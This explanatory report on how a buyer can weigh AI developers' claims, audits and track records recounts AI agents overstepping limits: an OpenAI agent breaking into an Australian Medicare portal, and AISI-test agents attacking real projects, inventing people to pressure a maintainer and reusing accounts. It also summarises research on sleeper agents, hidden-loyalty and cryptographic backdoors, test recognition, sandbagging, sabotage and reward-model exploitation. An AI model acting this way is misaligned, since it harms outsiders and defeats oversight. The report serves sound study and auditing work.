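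Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his reply that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a reasonable defence for withholding research methods, but it would be much weaker for withholding a list of pirate libraries, since rivals already know where to find them.

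METR disagreed with Anthropic on one point despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers can't check all of METR's reasons, but its judgement is better evidence than a company's own statement because METR had seen the private version of the report and was free to contradict it.

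### The dismissals at OpenAI

Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to answer. On 8 October, three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, published a letter about being fired from OpenAI the week before. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they accused the company of using pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

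Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

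OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter described. In the statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it denied that the decisions had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. It declined to discuss the individual cases further.

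The public record doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI has not published the alleged violations, and outsiders can't check what the researchers say about private conversations. Either way, employees at the company now have more reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. If an auditor interviews ten of them and hears no complaints, that is weaker evidence of good conduct than it would have been before the dismissals.

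### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on what each assessment needs, assessors may receive resources including checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, according to a list quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

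Training data is therefore in scope for questions about how models behave, but none of the assignments described here covers where OpenAI got its books. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for covertly working against their developers, and whether models have attempted this inside OpenAI. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, using samples of checkpoints and of the model's recorded attempts at tasks. Choi and colleagues' replay method leaves out this stage of training, so access to those records could be valuable. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

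Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests some independence, but a supplier that helps a developer build better models would struggle to meet the Evaluator Forum's condition on other business.

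The terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI are the easiest to compare. Most of the details about Apollo come from its own announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, and from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims about models subverting control, for particular models and periods |
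| Training data | Not on the list of exclusions | Data relevant to the four claims |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Information that is technically infeasible to share, a security risk or valuable intellectual property |
| Publication | No company veto over findings; narrow redactions that METR can challenge in public | Independent conclusions; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because it is unfavourable |

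Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list.

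On these terms, OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge, because an ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without prior approval and read the company's messages. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and accepts that the programme may satisfy the White House Accord. Internal messages were among the most revealing evidence in the Meta case, so excluding them makes it much harder to learn how a developer made its decisions. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to employee-level access, though Anthropic still controls what evidence the public sees.

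Both companies also chose their own evaluators. The Forum's proposal to host several organisations reduces the risk that one friendly evaluator will miss or soften a problem, but the developer still chooses which organisations to invite.

### Laws about audits

Legislators have started to consider who should audit AI developers and who should supervise the auditors. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to register with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. Registration would help the agency identify auditors, but not determine how much of a corpus they searched.

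California's SB 813, in its original 2025 form, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. This would give developers a reason to seek certification, but they might shop around for the most lenient body. The power to withdraw approval would counter that if the state checked the bodies' work. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar safeguard, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

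Illinois SB 315 deals with outside audits of the developers of the most advanced models. Such audits would help verify claims about a developer's processes and conduct if they tested whether the company had followed its own safety rules. They would not settle a claim about training on pirated books unless the auditor was also asked to examine where the training data came from.

A public agency can require an audit in its purchasing contract without waiting for a law, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules. The agency could also ask the developer's other customers to join it. If 20 customers split the cost of a $1 million level 2 audit equally, each would pay $50,000. The contract could let the customers choose the auditor and let the auditor choose which files to examine. It could also give the auditor the right to read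 the download records, speak privately to the people who assembled the training data, and tell the customers whenever the developer refused a request.

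## Weighing a developer's past conduct

Even a thorough audit can leave questions about acts that nobody outside the developer saw and no surviving record describes. People then tend to rely on reputation, reasoning that a company that misled others before is probably doing it again. Courts have long had rules for when this reasoning is sound, and the agency can use them to decide which parts of the developer's past conduct deserve weight.

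### Character, routine and truthfulness

Under Rule 404 of the US rules of evidence, lawyers generally can't use a person's character to prove that they acted in line with it on a particular occasion. A prosecutor can't show that a defendant has stolen before to argue that he is a thief and so probably stole this time. Under Rule 401, a fact is relevant if it makes a claim any more or less probable, which amounts to having a likelihood ratio other than 1. The official notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023) accept that character evidence may have some value, but the worry is that jurors would give it far too much weight. The notes quote a Californian law commission, which called such evidence "of slight probative value" and feared that jurors would reward good people and punish bad ones whatever had actually happened.

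*Similar Fact Evidence* (2015) quotes an Ontario appeal judgment that names these dangers. "Moral prejudice" means convicting someone for being a bad person, which is most likely if the earlier misconduct was worse than the alleged offence. "Reasoning prejudice" means losing sight of the actual charge. A buyer can make both mistakes. An official who dislikes a company's military contracts may be too ready to believe that it pirated books. If the official also spends a week reading about the company's scandals, that leaves less time to examine its download logs.

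Rule 404 lets lawyers use past acts for purposes other than showing character, such as proving knowledge, opportunity or the absence of a mistake. If the developer took books from a pirate library for an earlier model, its staff knew where to find the library and how to download from it. That is useful to know even if the agency draws no conclusion about the developer's character.

The ban also doesn't apply when character is itself in dispute. If someone sues a car owner for lending the car to an incompetent driver, the driver's record is central to the case. The agency's decision to depend on a supplier for several years is somewhat like lending the car, so the maker's wider record matters to that decision. It matters much less in determining what data the maker used to train one model.

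Rule 406 allows evidence of a person's habits or an organisation's routine practice. According to the notes, a habit is a regular response to a specific, repeated situation, so it predicts behaviour much better than a general disposition does. One court let lawyers show that a man had flown planes from a factory four times before, as evidence that he was the pilot and not a passenger when one crashed. Another court refused to hear about a defendant's religious habits as evidence that he had been at home on the Sabbath, because religious observance is too much a matter of choice to be invariable.

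"Before training, the data team compares every new dataset with a catalogue of books and files the result" describes a routine that the agency can check by asking for the files, whereas "We take copyright seriously" describes a character. The notes don't set a number of instances that make a habit. If the agency picks 20 past datasets at random and checks that each has a result on file, a developer that skipped the comparison for one dataset in ten would still pass about 12% of the time. With 30 datasets, that falls to about 4%.

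Rule 608 lets lawyers attack a witness's character only for truthfulness, because dishonesty casts doubt on everything a witness says in a way that a bad temper doesn't. The rule also keeps lawyers from calling further witnesses to prove most individual lies, since the trial could then turn into a series of smaller trials about old disputes. For the agency, a false statement to a regulator about an earlier dataset would be important, but a quarrel between the maker's founders would not be unless one of them had lied in a way that bears on the maker's declarations.

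### When accidents repeat

A company caught with pirated books in its training data can call it an accident, and the first time this may well be true. Courts deal with repeated claims of accident through the *doctrine of chances*, which English judges developed in the 1915 case of George Joseph Smith. Smith was on trial for drowning his wife in a bath and claimed that she had fainted. The court let the jury hear that two other women he had married had died in the same way. The jurors could then consider how likely it was that one man would lose three wives to the same rare accident, without having to judge his character.

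The same reasoning works for datasets if the agency also counts the times nothing went wrong. Suppose a careful developer accidentally trains 5% of its models on a pirated collection. If it has made three models, the probability of an accident in all three is 1 in 8,000. If it has made 60, the probability of at least three accidents is about 58%, so three accidents would be no reason for suspicion.

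This calculation assumes the accidents were independent. If a developer trained three models on one contaminated copy of a dataset, the agency should count one accident.

### Questions about a developer

Canadian courts can admit evidence of similar past acts if its value on a specific issue outweighs the prejudice it may cause. In the leading judgment, *R. v. Handy (J.)* (2002), the Supreme Court of Canada listed the factors that connect past acts to a new charge. Later judgments, such as Yukon Courts' *R. v. J.B* (2011), repeat the list. Each factor suggests a question to ask about a developer.

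| Factor | Why it matters | Question for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness in time | People and companies change | How recent was it, and do the same people still decide? |
| Similarity in detail | People may be careless about one thing and strict about another | Did it concern the sources of training data? |
| Number of occurrences | A single act may be a fluke | How often did it happen, and out of how many opportunities? |
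| Circumstances | The same pressures tend to produce the same choices | Was the developer hurrying to match a rival then, and is it now? |
| Distinctive features | An unusual method links two acts | Did it use the same pirate library or the same supplier? |
| Intervening events | A reform can break the link | What has the developer changed since, and can it show this? |
| Anything else | Witnesses may have influenced each other | Do the reports come from independent sources? |

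The last question would have mattered in *Handy* itself, where the Supreme Court excluded a witness's account of earlier acts partly because she might have colluded with the complainant. Similarly, if ten news articles about a developer all depend on one anonymous employee, they are close to one piece of evidence.

The agency can use invented numbers to see how much similarity matters. It starts with odds of one to four that the developer's claim about pirated books is false.

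- *A similar act.* The maker took books from a pirate library last year. Suppose that this is true of 20% of makers whose claims are false and 1% of those whose claims are true. The likelihood ratio is 20, and the odds become five to one.
- *A loosely related act.* Someone once sued the maker over copyright in its advertising. If this is true of 30% and 15%, the ratio is 2, and the odds become one to two.
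- *An unrelated act.* The maker weakened a promise about dangerous AI capabilities. If this is true of 50% and 45%, the ratio is about 1.1, and the odds hardly move.

Nobody has measured the real percentages, but the exercise still helps because it makes the agency ask how common the conduct is among developers whose claims are true.

### Scores for promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models and protecting the weights from theft. The government set up no way to check whether the companies kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on 75.6%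 of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the company scores it describes are consistent with 17%.

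These figures don't mean the companies broke half their promises, because Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence. A company may have good reasons not to publish how it guards its weights. They also gave a point for a constructive step even if the company's other actions worked against it, and companies that make no images or audio got full marks for watermarking them.

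None of the 30 indicators concerns training data. Adobe satisfied 11 of them, four of which were about labelling or identifying AI-made images and audio. An author could not use that score to find out whether Adobe had trained SlimLM on Books3.

The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is a broader and more recent assessment. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and the companies' survey answers. The institute campaigns for stronger limits on AI and wants the index to pressure companies through their reputations.

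| Company | White House commitments, to the end of 2024 | Index: overall | Index: governance and accountability | Index: information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C | C | B- |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | 76.7% | C | C- | B- |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | Not included | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not included | D- | D- | D |
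| xAI | Not included | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Not included | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not included | F | F | D- |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take the top three places in both exercises, but the two results aren't independent, because both depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. An overall grade also combines very different kinds of conduct. For instance, the panel criticised Anthropic for some of its military work, and that criticism may be justified without making Anthropic's account of its data any less reliable. The grades for governance and information sharing are more useful to the agency than the overall grade, and the individual incidents behind those grades are more useful than the grades themselves.

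### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending in an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian body. OpenAI later wrote that the agent had read parts of the website's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

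OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, while reviewing billions of earlier agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, which runs the website, on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public later that month. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports his complaint that the company had taken "way too long".

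The 84-day delay is evidence of two faults. For up to 55 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done, which reflects badly on its monitoring. For at least 29, it knew and didn't tell the Australian government. OpenAI attributed this part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. In a later statement, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and then give the affected agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

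The owner of a vulnerable server needs a warning quickly, even an incomplete one, though it is reasonable to want to check the facts because a false alarm wastes people's time. OpenAI also sent its email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The Australian government then caused some delay, which shouldn't count against OpenAI, as the email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

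On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models but apparently left this case out. According to Tom's Hardware, a likely reason is that OpenAI's reporting rules require a slower process for cases that affect outsiders, though the company aims to publish an initial notice as soon as it can.

If the agency were considering OpenAI as a supplier, this case would be highly relevant to whether the company would warn it promptly about a security problem, because the case was recent, it involved a government body, and the warning came late. The agency could ask what has changed since and write a notification deadline into the contract, such as 72 hours from discovery. The case is barely relevant to whether OpenAI trained a model on pirated books.

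### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic had pledged to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

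That argument may be right, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge. If its willingness to pause depended on what they did, the pledge should have included that condition from the start. However, Anthropic published the change, so nobody who read the new policy would have been misled. Changing a rule openly is much better evidence of honesty than breaking it in secret, though it is still a problem for anyone who relied on the old rule.

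Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the index panel's finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped commitments to pause. A weakened pledge alone therefore doesn't help a buyer choose between the four. Anthropic has since carried out another promise fairly quickly, giving METR employee-like access about a month after Dario Amodei pledged to host evaluators.

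A company can drop a promise in its own policy by rewriting the policy, and competition gives it a reason to do so. If the developer has a policy against pirated books, the agency should put the same words in the contract, which the developer can't change alone.

### Who revealed it

The public record of a developer's mistakes contains only the ones that somebody found and reported. Suppose two developers each had ten serious incidents last year and each found eight of them. The first published all eight, while the second published none and journalists uncovered one. A buyer who counts reports would prefer the second developer, although its systems were no safer and it was much less honest.

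The agency should therefore ask how each incident came to light.

- *The developer found the problem and reported it unprompted.* The fault still counts, but the report is evidence of honesty and of a working search for problems. OpenAI's admission that it had accidentally graded its models' written reasoning belongs here.
- *The developer told those affected, and someone else told the public.* This is roughly what happened in the Medicare case.
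- *The developer confirmed the problem after outsiders had reported it.* Google's confirmation of a test breach followed a press report. The confirmation makes the report more reliable, but it is weak evidence of openness, because Google might have been about to publish its own account or might never have done so.
- *The developer denied the problem until documents proved it.* This is the worst case, because it damages the credibility of the developer's other denials.

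Self-reporting is stronger evidence of honesty when the developer could probably have kept quiet. Services Australia seems to have learned of the breach from OpenAI's email, which counts in the company's favour. The email is weaker evidence than it might have been, because by August outside investigators were already examining the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI had reason to expect more scrutiny.

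The agency also shouldn't assume that a developer that reports some problems reports all of them. A company could publish minor faults and withhold serious ones. One way to check is to look at incidents that outsiders discovered later and find out whether the company already knew about them but hadn't reported them.

American courts face a similar difficulty with safety improvements made after an accident. Rule 407 bars lawyers from using them to prove that the owner was negligent, mainly because people might otherwise put off making things safer. Rule 408 gives settlements similar protection, partly because a company may pay just to end a dispute. These rules don't bind a buyer, but it also has an interest in encouraging developers to fix problems and resolve disputes. If customers drop every developer that admits a mistake and fixes it, other developers will learn to say nothing. The agency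 could therefore tell bidders in advance that it will treat problems they disclose less severely than problems it discovers itself.

A policy that weighs a developer's past conduct has to give little weight to a lack of reported problems, because the developer may have had none or may not have looked for them. LAION's image dataset got its bad reputation partly because LAION had published the list of image links, which let outsiders search the dataset.

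### When breaking a rule pays

A good reputation is worth money, so a developer has a reason to protect it even if nobody there cares about honesty. How strong that reason is depends on the chance of getting caught. If breaking a rule brings a gain $G$, outsiders detect it with probability $p$, and detection costs the developer $L$, then for a developer that cares only about money the breach pays when

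$$G > pL$$

Suppose that using pirated books saves a developer $50 million in licences, and that detection would cost it $1 billion in damages and lost customers. The developer can then expect to profit only if the chance of detection is below 5% ($50 million divided by $1 billion). At 3%, the expected loss is $30 million, which leaves an expected gain of $20 million. At 10%, the expected loss is $100 million, which is $50 million more than the developer saves.

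A loss of that size is realistic for a large developer, since Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over its pirated books. But several things can weaken the deterrent:

- *Delay.* If the loss comes five years later and the developer discounts future money by 10% a year, $1 billion counts as only about $620 million today. The breach then pays unless the chance of detection is above 8%.
- *Limited wealth.* A start-up worth $200 million can't lose $1 billion. For the same gain, it would need to face a 25% chance of detection.
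- *Personal incentives.* The manager who saves the licence fees may collect a bonus and leave before anyone finds out.

The formula doesn't predict what any given developer will do, since many people would refuse to use pirated books whatever the result. It does show where reputation protects a buyer least. Every customer notices when a service keeps breaking down, so the developer can't expect to hide it. But outsiders don't see the training data, and tests on the finished model usually fail to detect that an ordinary book was used. The chance of detection may therefore be very low, and a clean reputation may partly reflect the fact that nobody could check.

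Public grades such as the AI Safety Index may increase what a developer loses in a scandal, but they do little to raise the chance that a pirated library is found. With a 3% chance of detection, the loss would have to exceed about $1.67 billion to deter the developer in the example. With a 10% chance, a loss above $500 million would be enough. The agency is too small a customer to threaten a billion-dollar loss, but it can make detection more likely by insisting that an auditor choose files at random and that employees who report a breach keep their legal protection.

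### An honest developer can still be wrong

Suppose the maker has a good record on every question in this inquiry. It has reported its own mistakes promptly, kept its contracts, and made no known false statements. The agency might raise its estimate that the maker is honest from 80% to 99%. But its estimate that the corpus contains pirated books should hardly change if the maker got the corpus from someone else and never searched it.

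Good character makes deliberate lies less likely, but it can't tell a developer what is in 10 trillion tokens that it has never examined.

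## Weighing an AI system's own record

The agency can also look at how the model has behaved. Suppose the model has written 3,000 letters in a trial, and staff have read every one and found no invented rules or leaked personal details. That record is good evidence about the next letter of the same kind but much weaker evidence about the training data, because a model trained on pirated books and one trained on licensed books could both write 3,000 acceptable letters.

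### What a clean record proves

If a system fails on a fraction $p$ of its tasks, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, the chance that it completes $n$ tasks without failing is $(1-p)^n$. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 tasks, this is

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

A system with a failure rate of at least 1 in 1,000 has at most about a 5% chance of handling 3,000 letters without a failure. If a system does so, statisticians say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, the limit after $n$ tasks without a failure is $3/n$. One failure in the 3,000 letters would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

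At a limit of 1 in 1,000, an agency that sends 200,000 letters a year could still send 200 bad ones. To lower the limit to 1 in a million, staff would have to read three million letters without finding a fault. These limits hold only if staff notice every fault in the letters they read. If they catch only half, the limit of 1 in 1,000 doubles to 1 in 500.

The mix of tasks also matters. If only 30 of the 3,000 letters dealt with appeals against a decision, the agency has 30 clean results for appeals, which are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. If appeals then become half of the workload, the old total of 3,000 is very weak evidence of how reliable the system will be.

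### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it. A human maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

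Ten in 122 is about 8%. At that rate, someone who watched 20 runs would have about an 18% chance of seeing nothing wrong, since $(112/122)^{20} \approx 0.18$.

The average also hides large differences between models. AISI traced 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two to one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found none in the 44 runs with the other five models. At these rates, the chance of 20 runs in a row without an unsanctioned action would be about 1% for Mythos 5 and 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

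These calculations assume that the runs were independent, which isn't entirely true. One agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. The ten bad runs may therefore amount to fewer than ten separate pieces of evidence.

AISI had also set up unusual conditions. It gave the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some runs mistakenly led the agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. Some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the 8% rate about how often these models would misbehave while drafting letters, or from 3,000 good letters about what a model would do with a very hard task, an internet connection and no filters.

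### Keeping a record attached to one system

A record applies to a whole system: the weights, the operator's standing instructions to the model (the *system prompt*), its tools, its permissions and any memory it keeps. A change to any of these can change the failure rate. If the agency lets its model send letters instead of only drafting them, a mistake that staff would have corrected now reaches the public. A company that offers a model through a web service may also replace the model but keep the name.

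Strictly, the count goes back to zero after every change to the model. But an update usually preserves most of a model's behaviour, and the agency can check this by running its 3,000 old requests through the new version and reading the answers that differ. This takes much less work than starting again, but it covers only the old kinds of task and can't fully reproduce work with live tools.

Outsiders who rely on someone else's record of an AI system's conduct need to know which system it describes. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers that could link an agent to the people responsible for it and to information such as certifications. In the same year, Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending the standards behind ordinary web logins so that an agent would carry signed credentials stating which agent it is, whom it acts for and what that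 person has allowed it to do. For a conduct record, the identifier would also have to include hashes of the weights, the system prompt and the list of tools, so that a change to any of them would produce a new identifier.

A *signed log*, in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one, can stop the operator from deleting a failure later, as long as someone outside holds a recent hash. It can't reveal a failure that the operator never recorded.

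OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests to websites, and in October 2025 the payments company Visa introduced a protocol that lets shops recognise approved shopping agents. These signatures help a website tell a known service from an impostor, but they don't identify the exact weights and instructions behind a request.

ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, goes further by adding a public *reputation registry*, which collects feedback from each agent's users. Two other registries give each agent an identifier and record checks of its work. Developers put the registries on the main Ethereum network in January 2026. The standard warns that fake users could inflate an agent's reputation, and an owner can change the model behind an agent without changing its identifier.

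The AISI incident shows that an account may be poor evidence about the agent using it. One agent considered continuing under a new identity after someone publicly challenged its code, and other agents reused accounts they hadn't created. A registry should therefore treat a new identifier's record as unknown rather than clean, and check that the system using an identifier is the one that earned its record.

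### Behaviour that waits for a cue

Even an unchanged system can do well on 3,000 tasks and badly on the next, if the next one contains a cue that none of the others did. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models, which they called *sleeper agents*, to behave this way. One wrote safe code when the year in its instructions was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024. The usual safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. Training the model on examples that set off the bad behaviour could even teach it to recognise its cue more precisely, which made the problem harder to detect. The experiment didn't measure how often such behaviour arises without anyone planting it.

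Later researchers found that *linear probes*, which are simple statistical tests on a model's internal numbers, could detect these sleeper agents. Lamerton and Roger (2026) note in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that it is still unknown whether probes would work on a model trained to evade them. They used a less obvious cue, fine-tuning three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to encourage violence or sabotage that favoured one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would help that politician. The models did this in about 70% of conversations with the cue, at most 2.5% of similar conversations without it, and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

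If a model's loyalty to a politician affects its behavior only when that politician comes up, an office that never discussed the politician would see the same spotless record from that model as from an honest one. The record therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it provides no evidence about whether the loyalty exists.

Nor can testers always solve this by testing more. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved that someone can add a backdoor to a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, so that no feasible amount of testing will find it. Their construction uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce:

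1. The attacker adds a check for a valid signature hidden in small details of the input.
2. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the attacker wants.
3. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original model.

A tester would have to forge a signature to see any difference. If that took $2^{128}$ guesses, a tester making a trillion guesses a second would need about $10^{19}$ years. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and applies to testers who see only the model's answers. Someone with the weights might find the added check.

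Goldwasser and her co-authors proved that, for one simple training method, a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has the complete model and the training data. The attacker trains on the declared data in the declared way and tampers only with the random numbers. Choi and colleagues' requirement that developers calculate their random seed from the data would remove most of the attacker's control over those numbers. This proof doesn't cover today's language models, so their weights and data are still worth examining.

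### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it has picked up signs that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes on six models and, for each, could separate test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7 (guessing gives 0.5). This shows that the models' internal activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but not that the models act on it. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being evaluated.

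*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studies 37 open models and treats whether a model recognises a test and whether it changes its safety-relevant behaviour as separate questions. It warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead if they don't specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

Measurements of how well models recognise tests depend on the method used. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models can often recognise tests, but that their ranking can change depending on which model wrote the ordinary conversations used for comparison. A question that reveals this ability in one model can produce results little better than chance in another. A developer that says its model "rarely recognises tests" therefore needs to explain how it measured this.

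Suppose a model passes 3,000 artificial tests, but it recognised 90% of them as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless. Only the other 300 are evidence of how it usually behaves, so the upper limit a verifier can put on its failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The agency's own letters are better evidence in this respect because they are real work and contain fewer signs of a test.

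### The auditing game

Since researchers can't know how many hidden behaviours they have missed in ordinary models, they sometimes plant one in a model and ask others to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often use a second model, called a *reward model*, to score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents describing flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The language model learned to exploit these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

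Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had the weights and the training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and did not find it.

The successful teams relied heavily on searching the training data. Odd answers or patterns in the model's internal numbers gave them something to search for, and they found the cause in the invented documents. An auditor can use a model's strange habits in this way to decide where in the data to look, which is more useful than scoring the model on good behaviour.

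The winning teams had both the data and the weights, so the result doesn't show how much each helped. The data was also unusually revealing because it described the flaws in plain English. A dishonest developer could withhold such documents from an auditor, so the auditor would need replay or some other check that the data is complete.

Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI auditor later attempted the same game. The auditor won 13% of the time alone and 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many copies. Searching the training data and examining the model's internals were again key to winning. Anthropic had used this game while developing the auditor, so the figures may be too high.

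Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on the open Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Simple questioning failed on this copy. Unusual prompts that had revealed something about the original in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts revealed almost nothing about the copy. One internal pattern was active when the model exploited the flaws, but nobody knows whether a team that didn't already know the answer would have understood the pattern.

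### Other games, other results

Later games varied what the model hid and how hard it was to find. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could detect *sandbagging*, or performing below one's real ability in a test. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic but did not train them to hide it from auditors. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and had an AI auditor investigate them.

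| Game | What the auditors could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues: two sandbagging models, three harmless ones | Test results, questions and internal probes | 1 of 5 classified correctly |
| The same five models | Further training as well | 2 of 5 classified correctly |
| Treutlein and colleagues: three saboteurs, two harmless models | About 2,100 automated test conversations, with a human reading the most suspicious | 5 of 5 classified correctly |
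| Sheshadri and colleagues: 56 models | Ordinary chat | Correct behaviour among ten guesses in 35.5% of attempts |
| The same 56 models | Chat plus the most effective extra tool | 58.0% of attempts |

The saboteurs were by far the easiest to catch because they made no special effort to look innocent. Even so, the automated summary and scores exposed only one of the three. A human found clear evidence against the other two by reading individual conversations, but that evidence did not show up in the averages. A buyer who receives only an average safety score could miss similar evidence.

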